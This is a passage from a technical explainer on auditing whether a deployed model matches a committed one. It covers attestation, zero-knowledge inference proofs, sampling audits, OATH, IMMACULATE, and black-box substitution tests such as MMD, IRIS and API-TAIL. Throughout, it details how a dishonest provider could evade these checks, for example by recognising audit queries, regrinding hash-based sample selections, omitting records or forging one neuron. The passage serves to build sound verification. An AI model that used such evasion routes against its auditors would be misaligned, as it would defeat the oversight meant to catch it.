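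The applicant has to trust the chip maker. If the maker's signing keys leaked, or it certified a fake chip, lender B could produce a report that passes verification for a machine that runs g. Someone with physical access to a machine may also be able to extract its keys and forge reports, so Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the machines that issue certificates. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each reader can choose which one to trust. This makes a forged result less likely to mislead everyone, but it also makes the secret model more likely to leak, because a flaw in any one TEE could expose it.

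An inspector also has to read the serving code, because the processor measures the code but does not check what it does. Steps 2 and 7 of the example depend on this inspection. A server could load h, report its commitment correctly, and then fetch g from another disk to make the decisions. The inspector should therefore check that the code runs the same model it hashes, and that no later rule replaces the score. The inspector has to repeat these checks after every update, because each update changes m and requires a new reference value.

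Attestation does not reveal errors in approved software or incorrect input data. During Anthropic's compiler fault of August 2025, a TEE would have reported measurements that matched the intended release, since the bug was in software that the company meant to run. Similarly, if the lender's model uses a credit history from an outside database, the TEE will process whatever history the lender supplies. The applicant could detect a false history if the signed report included a hash of the complete input and the lender had to show her that input on request.

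Finally, her application has to go through the attested machine. The lender could keep one such machine for inspectors and the few customers whose phones check the report, and send everyone else to an ordinary server running g. This would require no forgery. Customers who apply through a broker or on paper never connect to the machine, so they cannot perform the check themselves.

The lender can close much of this gap by attaching a signed report to every decision letter, as in the inference protocol of Schnabl and colleagues. The report would cover the commitment, the application and the outcome, and the applicant or an auditor could check it months later. The 1,600 decisions by the backup rule and the 400 by staff in the lender's statement for April to September would be identifiable, because their letters would have no matching report. An applicant who does not trust the chip maker would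 need evidence from the computation itself.

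## Proofs and random checks on individual answers

A proof of inference is evidence of this kind. It shows that a given answer is what the committed model returns for a given input, whichever machine did the computing and whoever made its chip. For the applicant whom the lender refused, the input x is her application and the answer y is the refusal. The lender's statement has the same form as its fairness claim:

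- Public: the commitment com, the application x, the answer y.
- Private: the model h, the random number ρ.
- Proved: com = H(h ‖ ρ), and y = h(x).

The fairness proof also contains com = H(h ‖ ρ), and the lender can know only one model that matches com, so the model that passed the parity test is the one that produced her answer. Lender B, which certified h but serves g, cannot prove y = h(x) for anyone whom g refuses and h would approve, because the equation is false for that person.

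When the substitute g gives the same answer as the committed model h, lender B can run h afterwards and prove that answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes the same feature in a system for language models. The system's proofs show that the provider holds a correct record of the computation, but not which processor produced it. The applicant is no worse off when g and h agree, because h would have refused her too. This agreement does weaken random checks, because they can expose a substitute only where its answers differ from those of h.

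She still has to compare the public part of the statement with her own papers. The proof verifies even if x contains somebody else's income, or if com belongs to a log entry that the lender closed a year ago. The proof also only ties her refusal to the certificate behind com, which may be weak.

### Challenging an answer

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, worked out this design for most common types of model. The provider publishes the model's accuracy or fairness results with proofs that contain a hash of the private weights. A user who later receives an answer can challenge the provider to prove that weights with the same hash produce it.

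In a strategy that South and colleagues call "predict, then prove", the provider answers immediately, saves the input and output, and computes the proof seconds or minutes later. Users can challenge random answers or ones that look suspicious, and either the user or the provider could pay for the proof.

A delayed proof is safe only if the lender has signed its letter. Otherwise lender B could respond to a challenge by falsely claiming that it had approved the applicant. If the model makes random choices, the lender also must not pick the random numbers itself, since it could search for ones that make h give g's answer. In OATH, the system built by Franzese and colleagues, the client and the provider generate the random numbers together.

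### What a proof costs

The time needed to produce a proof depends mostly on the size of the model. Franzese and colleagues report that FairProof takes about four minutes (236 seconds) per query for a network of 130 parameters, although part of that time is spent proving that the model treats the customer fairly. They estimate that Mystique, an optimised system that proves only inference, would need about nine minutes per query for ResNet-101, a far larger image classifier.

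In 2024, zkLLM could produce proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, taking under fifteen minutes per inference, according to Solberg (2026) in *Sable*. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, list zkLLM among systems that cover only parts of the computation. Their system proves every token of a reply, and verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. They raised the system's speed to 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines.

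Two other systems from 2026 handle much larger models. Solberg's Sable proves a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model for 6.4 cents. FlashProve, from Anthropic, works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. The figures for FlashProve in the table come from Solberg.

| System | Model | Speed of proving | Keeps the weights secret |
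|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof (2024) | Classifier, 130 parameters | 236 seconds per query | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Language models, up to 13 billion | Under 15 minutes per inference | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU | Yes |

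Much of the recent gain comes from running the prover on GPUs. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) converted DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and timed some of its components on an ordinary processor. One matrix multiplication took 204,138 seconds to prove, more than two days. Proofs about the weight matrix took about 95% of that time, and a provider can reuse them for later questions. The rest would still take two and a half hours for each new question, and the model performs many such multiplications.

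Even the fastest systems need far more computing for the proof than for the answer. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary eight-GPU server needs to read the same text. With that much extra computing, a chat company could hardly prove every reply, but it could prove a few thousand a day.

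The proof may also cover less than the whole reply. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks a single token, the most likely one to follow the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token against a looser rule. FlashProve does not check the random choice between possible tokens, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still verifies. Sable covers all the generated tokens, the rule for stopping and the random choices. But its proofs reveal some information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so the lender could not use the current version of Sable for h.

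Numerical precision is also a problem, as it was for PANDA's robustness proofs. Sable and FlashProve prove the computations of an integer version of the model, so the provider has to serve that version for the proof to apply to its answers. In a standard test on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the usual 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from its 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The effect on usefulness may be small, since two other models that Solberg converted scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

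Song considers the integer version a more basic problem than the cost. If a company keeps serving its ordinary model, its answers will sometimes differ from the integer version's. When that happens, an honest company can't prove what it said, and a user can't tell this failure from cheating.

### How many answers to check

When a proof for every answer costs too much, the lender can prove a random selection. Suppose that a fraction f of its recorded answers differ from what the committed model would have given. As with the auditor's sample from the decision log, k random checks all miss these answers with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

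1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

For a 95% chance, k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), which is close to 3/f. The auditor needs 299 checks if f is 1% and 2,995 if f is 0.1%. The total number of answers hardly matters, so a service with a billion customers needs about as many checks as one with a million.

Lender B could falsify its decision log, but it cannot prove a decision that h would not have made. If the lender used a network the size of ResNet-101 and each proof took nine minutes, it would take one machine 606 days to prove all 97,000 decisions attributed to the committed model between April and September, but less than two days to complete the 299 checks.

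The fraction f counts only answers that differ, so it can be much smaller than the share of traffic that went to g. If g handles 10% of applications and reverses h's decision in 5% of those, f is only 0.5%, and the auditor needs 598 checks. Recording the score as well as the decision would make the lender easier to catch without extra work. Two different models seldom give the same applicant the same score to several decimal places, so nearly all of g's answers would differ, f would be close to 10%, and 29 checks would be enough.

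A clean result limits f but does not show that it is zero. After 299 successful checks, about 970 of the 97,000 decisions could still have come from elsewhere. An applicant who suspects that the lender singled her out gets almost nothing from such an audit, because it had only a 0.3% chance of including her decision. She needs a right to challenge her own decision, as in South and colleagues' design.

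### Conditions for a random check

The arithmetic assumes that the lender fixes its records before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise the lender could run h on the selected applications and replace g's answers before handing them over. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) applies this rule to language models. The provider commits to a record of features inside the model before the verifier asks about any of them. It therefore cannot serve one model and run the advertised one only to answer the checks.

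The lender must also be unable to predict or influence the selection. As when drawing audit data, the auditor can use public random bits that appear after the lender has fixed the records. Some systems instead compute the selection from a hash of the committed records, to avoid needing an outside source. The lender can then change an irrelevant number in its records, recompute the hash and check whether the new selection is harmless. With f = 1% and 299 checks, about one selection in twenty is harmless, so lender B would need around twenty attempts, which it could make in private.

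More checks can offset the provider's repeated attempts. Song aims to keep the chance of a wrong acceptance below 2⁻⁴⁰ even if the provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half of the computation is bad, this takes 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in all. If a tenth is bad, it takes 2,073 in all. The system needs far fewer samples if a trusted outside party can make a single random draw.

Finally, the records have to include every answer. If the lender stores only the decisions that h made, no number of checks will find the rest. One solution is to put each day's decisions into a Merkle tree, publish the root, and send each applicant an inclusion proof with her letter. Anyone whose proof is missing or fails then has grounds for a complaint. The auditor should also look for invented applicants, because the lender could make f ten times smaller by adding 900,000 of them, all scored by h,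 to 100,000 real ones.

### OATH step by step

Franzese and colleagues designed OATH so that the auditor receives a trace of every answer from the client who got it. For the loan service, it would work in three phases:

1. **Certification.** The lender commits to its model and cut-offs and proves that they meet the fairness threshold on a calibration dataset. The lender may choose this dataset itself.
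2. **Answering.** The applicant and the lender jointly generate a random number r. She signs her application q together with r and sends both to the lender, which checks her signature, computes the decision o, signs q, r and o together, and returns them. She checks that signature and sends the hash H(q ‖ r ‖ o) to the auditor.
3. **Audit.** The lender commits to its records of all the applications and decisions, and proves that the approval gap across them is below the threshold. The auditor then draws ν records at random from each of the two groups. For each one, the lender proves that the committed model gives o for q and r, and that the record hashes to the string the applicant sent.

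The last of these proofs keeps the lender from altering an application or a decision afterwards. The auditor sees neither the applications nor the decisions, and learns only the group sizes and which records the draw selected. If a check fails, the signatures show which side is to blame, because each side holds a message that only the other could have signed.

The audit also makes up for a weakness of phase 1, where a lender could pass certification by choosing a dataset that makes its model look good. In phase 3, the lender has to prove the gap among its actual applicants. An applicant in June can learn something about how the service treated people like her, as well as how h performed on S.

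Let ε be the difference between the gap that the lender reports and the gap that an honest lender would have reported. Franzese and colleagues prove that the audit catches a dishonest lender with probability

p ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

The factor of one half appears because the gap is the difference between two approval rates. To change the gap by ε with false decisions, the lender has to change at least one group's rate by ε/2 or more, so at least that share of the group's records must be false. If the honest gap is 0.08 and the lender reports 0.05, then ε is 0.03, and 200 checks in each group have at least a 95% chance of finding a false record.

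In their experiments, Franzese and colleagues used 3,800 checks per group, 7,600 in all. A distortion of 0.01 then escapes with a probability of at most 5.34 × 10⁻⁹, and one of 0.0025 with at most 0.9%. (One passage of their paper attaches the smaller figure to 1,000 checks per group, for which the formula gives about 0.7%.)

The client-facing phase took about 0.23 seconds per query on a laptop regardless of the model, and most of that time went to exchanging messages. Auditing 7,600 answers took about 5,000 seconds, or roughly two thirds of a second each, for logistic regression, a simple type of model that many lenders use for scoring. At that rate, the lender could prove all 97,000 decisions in about 18 hours and would not need to sample.

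For a network of 42.5 million parameters, the audit takes an average of 9.7 seconds of computing time per answer, counting every answer in the period, checked or not. This figure is an estimate based on Mystique's published speed, because Franzese and colleagues did not run the audit on a network of that size. At nine minutes each, 7,600 proofs would take one machine 47 days, although the lender could divide the work among many machines.

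OATH assumes that the lender, the auditor and the applicants do not collude, and that none of them can create fake clients. Franzese and colleagues consider collusion unlikely because companies and regulators face severe legal penalties for it. Even without collusion, most applicants use the lender's own website, so the lender supplies the page that is supposed to send the hash to the auditor. It could leave that step out for the applicants it sends to g. As with hardware attestation, applicants need software from someone other than the lender.

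### Checks that tolerate rounding

OATH still needs a full proof of inference for each answer in the sample, and the proof has to reproduce the answer exactly. *IMMACULATE* relaxes the requirement of exact reproduction for language models. After publishing the commitment to its full-precision model, the provider serves its ordinary model. For each token, it also saves the model's scores for the possible next tokens, and it returns a commitment to those scores with the reply. This takes about a kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, and slows the service by 1% or less.

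The auditor poses as a customer and reveals her identity as soon as she has the reply. The provider must then prove that the saved scores lead to that reply, and prove how far those scores are from the ones the committed model gives when run on the same tokens. This distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tokens.

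Small distances are normal even in honest service, but large ones are rare. For the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the provider ran the model honestly at 16-bit precision, at 1.7% when it secretly used 8-bit numbers, and at 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter version. The auditor flags a reply if too many of its steps exceed a set distance.

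With a limit strict enough that it should flag fewer than one honest reply in 100,000, the test flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of the 8-bit replies and between 42% and 99% of the replies from a smaller model. The false-alarm rate is an extrapolation, because the experiments covered only a few thousand replies and the test flagged none of the honest ones.

A weak test can still work if the auditor repeats it often enough. If each check catches a bad answer with probability d, the sampling formula applies with fd in place of f. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of those, fd is 0.1%, so the auditor needs about 3,000 checks. *IMMACULATE* proposes that many a day and allows up to three flags, since an honest provider may be flagged by chance. The cheating provider would then fail on about one day in three and would be very unlikely to go a month without failing.

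This assumes that the provider cheats on at least a tenth of its traffic and doesn't recognise the auditor. Both assumptions are reasonable for a chat service that wants to save money, but less so for the lender. A lender that wants to refuse one particular person would cheat on far less than a tenth of its traffic, and its auditor would have to invent people with plausible addresses and credit histories to avoid being recognised.

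Although *IMMACULATE* presents the method as working without trusted hardware, its prototype computes the reference scores inside an Intel TDX enclave, so anyone relying on it would have to trust Intel. The computation takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original reply, which is practical only because few replies need it. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave but would require more computation.

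### Checks on part of a computation

A different way to save effort is to check only some steps of each answer. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the provider commit to its weights in advance and then, for each answer, to the value of every neuron in the network. The verifier picks a neuron in the output layer at random. The provider reveals that neuron's value aⱼ, the values aᵢ of the neurons that feed into it and the weights wᵢⱼ between them, and the verifier checks that

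aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

where φ is the network's activation function. The verifier then moves to a random neuron among those that feed into aⱼ and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

They first considered testing single neurons at random, but the values in two different models tend to diverge only in the later layers, so a test in an early layer would usually pass even if the provider ran a different model. A path always includes the later layers and ends at the input, which the provider cannot change. The provider makes only hashes and a few openings, so proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

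In Anchuri and colleagues' experiments, the test distinguished every pair of models that behaved very differently. For one pair, they trained one image classifier to tell dogs from cats and another to tell dogs from squirrels, then compared the two on 3,522 pictures of dogs. They also tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Several attempts to forge a convincing set of values for a false answer failed.

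A forgery would be harder to detect if the provider computed everything honestly except for one neuron, whose value it changed by enough to alter the answer. If that neuron's layer has N neurons, a random path goes through that neuron with a probability of 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of noticing the change. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the problem open for language models. The same forgery also appears to work on a yes-or-no classifier, such as the lender's model, if changing one neuron can push the score across the cut-off. Anchuri and colleagues suggest instead that such a classifier is safe, because a cheat can only flip its answer.

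The method also reveals the weights along each path. An auditor bound to secrecy could use it on h, but an ordinary applicant would learn the model piece by piece over many checks. The method works best against a company that runs a cheaper model without forging anything.

Song's system also samples parts of each answer, but proves the sampled parts in zero knowledge. It checks each block of the computation against the inputs the serving software recorded, so rounding errors do not build up from one block to the next, and the provider can keep its ordinary floating-point software. One proof for a model of 600 million parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. Song has not yet proved that this faster version reveals nothing.

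The drawback is that, at the default setting, the scheme tolerates a provider getting just under half of the computation wrong, or replacing just under half of the tokens, in every reply. Song argues that realistic ways to save computation would exceed this limit, since switching to a smaller model or to 8-bit numbers makes nearly every block wrong. But he also describes an exception, in which a provider blanks out the earlier part of a conversation after the first few layers. He estimates that this could skip 92% of the work on that text while only about 4% of the computation counted as wrong. He leaves it out of the guarantee because he considers it too exotic to be likely.

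### Running the model again

If the weights are public, or an inspector may see them in confidence, rerunning the committed model on recorded inputs can replace the proofs, as in the audit of the lender's statement. However, a large model may give different outputs when run twice on the same input, even if nobody cheats.

The cause is the order of addition. Computers round after each step, so a sum can depend on how its terms are grouped. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU adds up thousands of products for each neuron. Solberg explains that the order of these additions depends on the program that performs them and on how many requests the server is handling together. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers on the same machine, depending on how busy it is.

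For a credit score, the difference matters only to someone almost exactly at the cut-off. In a language model, it can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and every later word then depends on a different text. An inspector who compared only the final replies would accuse many honest companies.

The inspector can avoid this by feeding the recorded reply back into the model one token at a time and comparing the scores at each step, as *IMMACULATE* does. TOPLOC, a 2025 method for open models, has the provider store a compact hash of values from inside the model, which a verifier with the weights can check approximately. Any such comparison needs a tolerance, so a company can make small cost-saving changes without being detected. That is why so few of the 8-bit replies stood out in IMMACULATE's tests. Integer arithmetic removes the need for a tolerance, because whole-number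 addition gives the same total in any order, but the company then has to serve the integer model.

If the weights are public and the records use whole numbers, the inspector doesn't need a GPU. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying a matrix W by a vector x to get y. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check such products. The inspector picks a secret random vector r and computes u = rᵀW once, then checks that u · x equals r · y for each recorded x and y. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each check takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 17 million, and a false y will almost never pass. The provider has to record the intermediate vectors and commit to them before the inspector picks which ones to check.

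All these comparisons rely on the provider's records, and a dishonest provider may leave some answers out. An inspector could get an independent record from a network tap, which copies the traffic on the cables between the servers and the outside world. The inspector would re-run a random sample of that traffic in a secure room, using the weights and random seeds supplied by the provider. The inspector would also need the keys to decrypt the traffic, and would have to know that no other cable or wireless link leaves the building.

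Few private companies would agree to this. If a lender refuses to supply proofs, records or access, outsiders can study only the model's answers.

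## Testing the service from outside

A tester who can only send a service questions and read its answers can still check whether it behaves like a particular model. She needs a reference, a source of answers she knows come from that model. If the weights are public, she can run the model herself. Most research on such tests concerns language models sold through programming interfaces (APIs), where anyone can buy answers for a few cents and a provider can save money by serving a smaller model than it advertises.

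### Comparing two distributions

With a reference copy of a scoring model, the tester would send one application to both the copy and the service and compare the scores. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two honest replies to the same prompt usually differ, and she has to compare distributions. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives the reply y to the prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the service does. The null hypothesis is

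H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test and every reply y

The false-alarm rate is the chance that the test rejects H₀ when H₀ is true. The power is the chance that the test rejects H₀ when the service differs.

Judging replies one at a time hardly works. Text classifiers trained to tell a quantised model's replies from the original's have an accuracy of around 50%, no better than guessing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole batches instead. For each prompt, the tester collects several replies from the reference and several from the service. She measures how similar two replies are by the share of positions at which they have the same token, and computes

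MMD = (average similarity of two reference replies) + (average similarity of two service replies) − 2 × (average similarity of one reply from each)

If two reference replies match at 24% of positions on average, two service replies at 28%, and one of each at 22%, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is 0.24 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.08. If the reference and service replies have the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance and the MMD is close to zero. To judge whether 0.08 is too large to be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two batches many times and recompute the MMD each time. She rejects H₀ at the 5% level if 0.08 exceeds 95% of the recomputed values.

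Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models, with 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage. With ten replies per prompt from each of the two versions being compared, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It seldom detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Swaps between different models were easier to detect, and the only ones the test sometimes missed were between models in the Llama family.

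They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies were running for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint passed if its replies were consistent with Meta's published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed. Each audit cost at most a dollar. The replies from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

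A failure of this kind does not prove that the provider swapped the weights, because the test compares served systems. Perplexity's replies varied less than the reference model's, which a different sampling setting could also cause. For a reader who wants to know whether a certificate still applies, a failure is a reason to ask the provider what it changed. A pass is limited evidence that nothing changed, because a test with a power of 77% misses nearly one in four altered services.

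### Substituting part of the traffic

A provider can save money more discreetly by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If a share ε of requests goes to a substitute with distribution R, the service's distribution becomes

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

The MMD is a squared distance, so when a fraction ε of replies come from a substitute model, it is ε² times its value for a full substitution. At ε = 10%, it is a hundredth of that value. The random error in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of replies, so the tester needs about a hundred times as many. If 250 replies would reveal a full substitution, she would need about 25,000 to reveal a 10% one.

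A test needs fewer replies if it looks for individual odd ones. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test that prompts a service for random digits or coin tosses. Language models are bad at producing random results, and each is biased in its own way. A classifier trained on replies from known models flags any of the service's replies that would be unusual for the advertised model. Suppose it flags 5% of replies from the advertised model and 45% of replies from a substitute. If it flags 17% of the service's replies, the substitute's share is (0.17 − 0.05) / (0.45 − 0.05), or 30%. At that level of substitution, IRIS had an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017 on pairs of models that differed enough for the test to work. Its estimates were within 4 percentage points of the true share when the substitute was one of the known models.

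IRIS also exposed a problem with sensitive tests. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and detected a difference in 14. They attribute this to differences in quantisation and in the low-level code that runs the model. A customer might want to know about such differences, but they do not show that any provider served another model. If nearly all providers differ detectably from one another, testing whether a service exactly matches a reference copy will flag honest providers as well as cheats.

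### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reference with a set of acceptable configurations. Its null hypothesis is that the service runs the advertised model in one of these configurations, which vary in sampling temperature (which controls how random the replies are), word-repetition penalty, default system prompt and numerical precision. The tester needs the model's weights, but only one reply to each of 200 ordinary prompts.

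First, she runs the advertised model over each reply and records how surprising it finds every token. If the model gives a token probability p, the surprisal is −log p. The model's own probabilities also determine the expected surprisal at each position and its variance, so the reply as a whole gets the score

z = (total surprisal − expected total) / √(total variance)

If the total is 165, the expected total is 120 and the variance is 150, then z is about 3.7. The advertised model would rarely produce a reply with a z this high.

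Next, she finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch are centred on zero. A provider's settings affect all its replies, so this step corrects for most of the variation between honest providers. Replies from a substitute model tend to remain unusual at any temperature. Finally, she counts the replies with z above 3. To set the limit for this count, she runs the advertised model herself in each of 16 to 19 configurations and takes the highest count that any of them would normally produce. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven in 200.

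Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses. On 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, their test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.069. They then built test cases in which a substitute model wrote 10% of the replies, using six substitutes and both short and long replies. The test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings, and the median was 0.99. Versions of the MMD test and of another published test, calibrated for the same honest configurations, had no power in the settings where Mei and colleagues compared them.

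In the other three settings, the power was 0.33, 0.42 and 0.00. The substitute in all three was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. The zero was for long replies from the developer's own platform, and doubling the number of requests did not help. In such a test, about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute, and the count stays under the limit if the advertised model could plausibly have written most of them. This weakness matters for certificates because a provider that delays an upgrade, or restores an old file by mistake, serves this kind of substitute.

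Allowing for honest differences also limits what a pass can show. The acceptable configurations include some with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so the test is not meant to reveal whether the provider serves a quantised copy that the certificate does not cover. The set of acceptable configurations must still be broad. When Mei and colleagues left out the repetition penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short replies. Even with the full set, the test flagged one provider, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

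One audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took at most eight minutes on a GPU, so a tester could repeat it every week. At a false-alarm rate of 0.069, an honest provider would then fail between three and four times a year on average. A single failure should therefore lead to a second test with new prompts before anyone accuses the provider.

A provider that recognises a test can answer it with the advertised model and use the substitute for everyone else. Requests for hundreds of random digits are easy to notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method designed to avoid conspicuous query patterns, and API-TAIL uses real conversations along with code and mathematics questions. Ordinary-looking prompts make a test harder to recognise, but a tester who sends them all from one new account may still stand out.

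### The missing reference for a private model

API-TAIL and the rank-based test compare a service with weights that the tester can run. A tester who has only a hiding commitment to the weights can't run them. She could buy a million answers from the loan service and learn a lot about the served model, but she would have no answers from the committed model to compare them with.

Some tests use another service as the reference. *KBF* (2026) describes a check on resellers of commercial models, whose weights are usually secret. The tester finds questions at the edge of a model's knowledge that the developer's official API answers consistently, then asks the reseller the same questions. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its experiments and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8%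 of endpoints failed a fingerprint test, and one that advertised GPT-5 appeared to run the much smaller GLM-4-9B.

A match with the official API shows that the reseller serves what the developer serves, but not that the developer serves the model it committed to. The loan service is itself the official API, so testing it requires another reference. Gao and colleagues suggest using the same API at an earlier date. That would reveal a change between March and June, but not which of the two models, if either, was the committed model h.

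An auditor who sees the private model once can prepare a reference for later. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) describes a way to do this with a watermark. The auditor secretly chooses a set of words for each model and trains a small adapter that makes the model favour them when it summarises its reasoning for the user. Afterwards the auditor needs only the published summaries and the secret key to check whether those words appear as often as they should. But the watermark is only in the summary, so a provider that generates the answer separately could use another model for it. The scheme also distinguishes models only by family and size, so it would not separate h from a retrained version of h, and it cannot be applied to a credit-scoring model, which writes no summaries.

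### Comparing audit answers with public answers

The remaining option is for the auditor to record some of h's decisions while the lender is cooperating with the audit. The fairness proof reveals only that the approval gap is small enough, so the auditor has to request these decisions separately. The lender could disclose h's decisions on a few hundred applications, with a proof of inference for each decision to show that it came from the committed model. The auditor can then submit the same applications through the public website and compare the results.

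If all the decisions match, the service gave h's answers to those applications on that day. If the auditor also drew 299 applications at random and the lender treated them like any others, the auditor can conclude that the service differs from h on at most about 1% of decisions, by the same arithmetic as for random checks of the lender's records. The match doesn't show that the server holds h, because another model may agree with h on nearly everyone. Adding applications close to the cut-off, where two models are most likely to disagree, makes the comparison more sensitive, but only the random ones support the 1% limit.

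One mismatch shows that the committed system, given the same input, did not produce that decision. The cause may be harmless. An employee may have overruled the score, or the credit history that the lender looked up may have changed since the audit. According to the lender's statement for April to September, 3% of decisions came from a backup rule, a trial or staff, so about nine of 299 test applications would have been decided that way. The auditor should ask the lender to explain each mismatch and check the explanation against its records. Several unexplained mismatches would be strong evidence against the claim that the service runs h.

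*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, revised 2026) shows why the second source of answers is necessary. It considers a platform that answers auditors through a special interface and users through another. The platform can give the auditor any set of answers that passes the fairness test, and the auditor cannot tell from those answers whether the platform is really fair. Asking more questions through the same interface does not help. This concern has some basis in practice, as researchers who studied TikTok around the 2024 European elections found discrepancies between its official API and its public interface.

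The two sources often record different things, so some honest answers will seem to conflict. The auditor may know applicants' sex in one source and only their first names in the other, for example. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore compare the number of conflicts with the number that such errors would cause. If the auditor matches a share p of honest answers correctly and the platform falsifies a share γ, the expected share of conflicts is

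γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

In an experiment on census data, a method that guessed gender from names was right 94.2% of the time. At that accuracy, an honest platform would show about seven conflicts in 127 comparisons, and a platform that falsified a tenth of its answers would show about 19. The test had a reported power of 70% with 127 comparisons in a total budget of 750 queries. The auditor has to measure this accuracy independently, because a platform that supplies the figure can pass off its falsifications as errors in the guesses.

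### Canaries and hidden questions

If the auditor submits the audit applications to the website a second time, the lender has already seen them and could keep a list of the answers it should give. The auditor can avoid this by collecting public answers before the audit. Real applicants could hand over their applications and the lender's reply letters, and the auditor could then include those applications in the audit. An audit question whose public answer the auditor already knows is called a canary.

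*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much canaries help when the provider has made no commitment and can alter any answer it gives the auditor. Suppose the true approval gap on the audit questions is d, the threshold is t and the smaller group has n_min members. Each altered answer moves the gap by at most 1/n_min, so the provider has to alter at least (d − t) × n_min answers. With 200 women and 200 men, a true gap of 0.06 and a threshold of 0.05, it has to alter only two answers.

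If the provider alters m of n answers and the auditor has k canaries, the chance that at least one canary exposes it is

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

Here q is the probability that a canary looks like any other question to the provider. With n = 400, m = 2, k = 20 and perfectly disguised canaries (q = 1), the chance is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. To reach a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 600 canaries, more than the number of questions in the audit.

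Godinot and colleagues propose to make the provider alter more answers by hiding which questions count. In their protocol, called R²esPIR, the auditor and provider agree on a large candidate set, and the provider answers every question in it and commits to the table of answers. The auditor then reads a random part of the table by private information retrieval, a technique for looking up an entry without revealing which one:

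1. The auditor writes a list of zeros with a single one at the position it wants, encrypts every number in the list and sends it to the provider.
2. The provider multiplies each answer in its table by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, which the encryption allows it to do without reading them.
3. The auditor decrypts the sum. Every answer except the wanted one was multiplied by zero, so the sum is that answer.

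A lookup takes about a millisecond in a 128-kilobyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers. The auditor can also verify that the provider used the table it committed to. The auditor learns only the answers it looks up, so the larger set does not reveal more about the model.

Suppose the candidate set has 2,000 questions, half about women and half about men, and the auditor reads 400 of them without revealing which. The provider no longer knows which answers to alter. To lower the gap across the whole set from 0.06 to 0.05, it has to alter ten answers, still 0.5% of the total, so the canaries are no more likely to expose it. But the gap among the 400 questions varies by chance, so the provider would still fail about half the time. It has to remove the whole gap to make failure as unlikely as it can.

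| What the provider does | Answers altered | Share of all answers | Chance that 20 canaries expose it |
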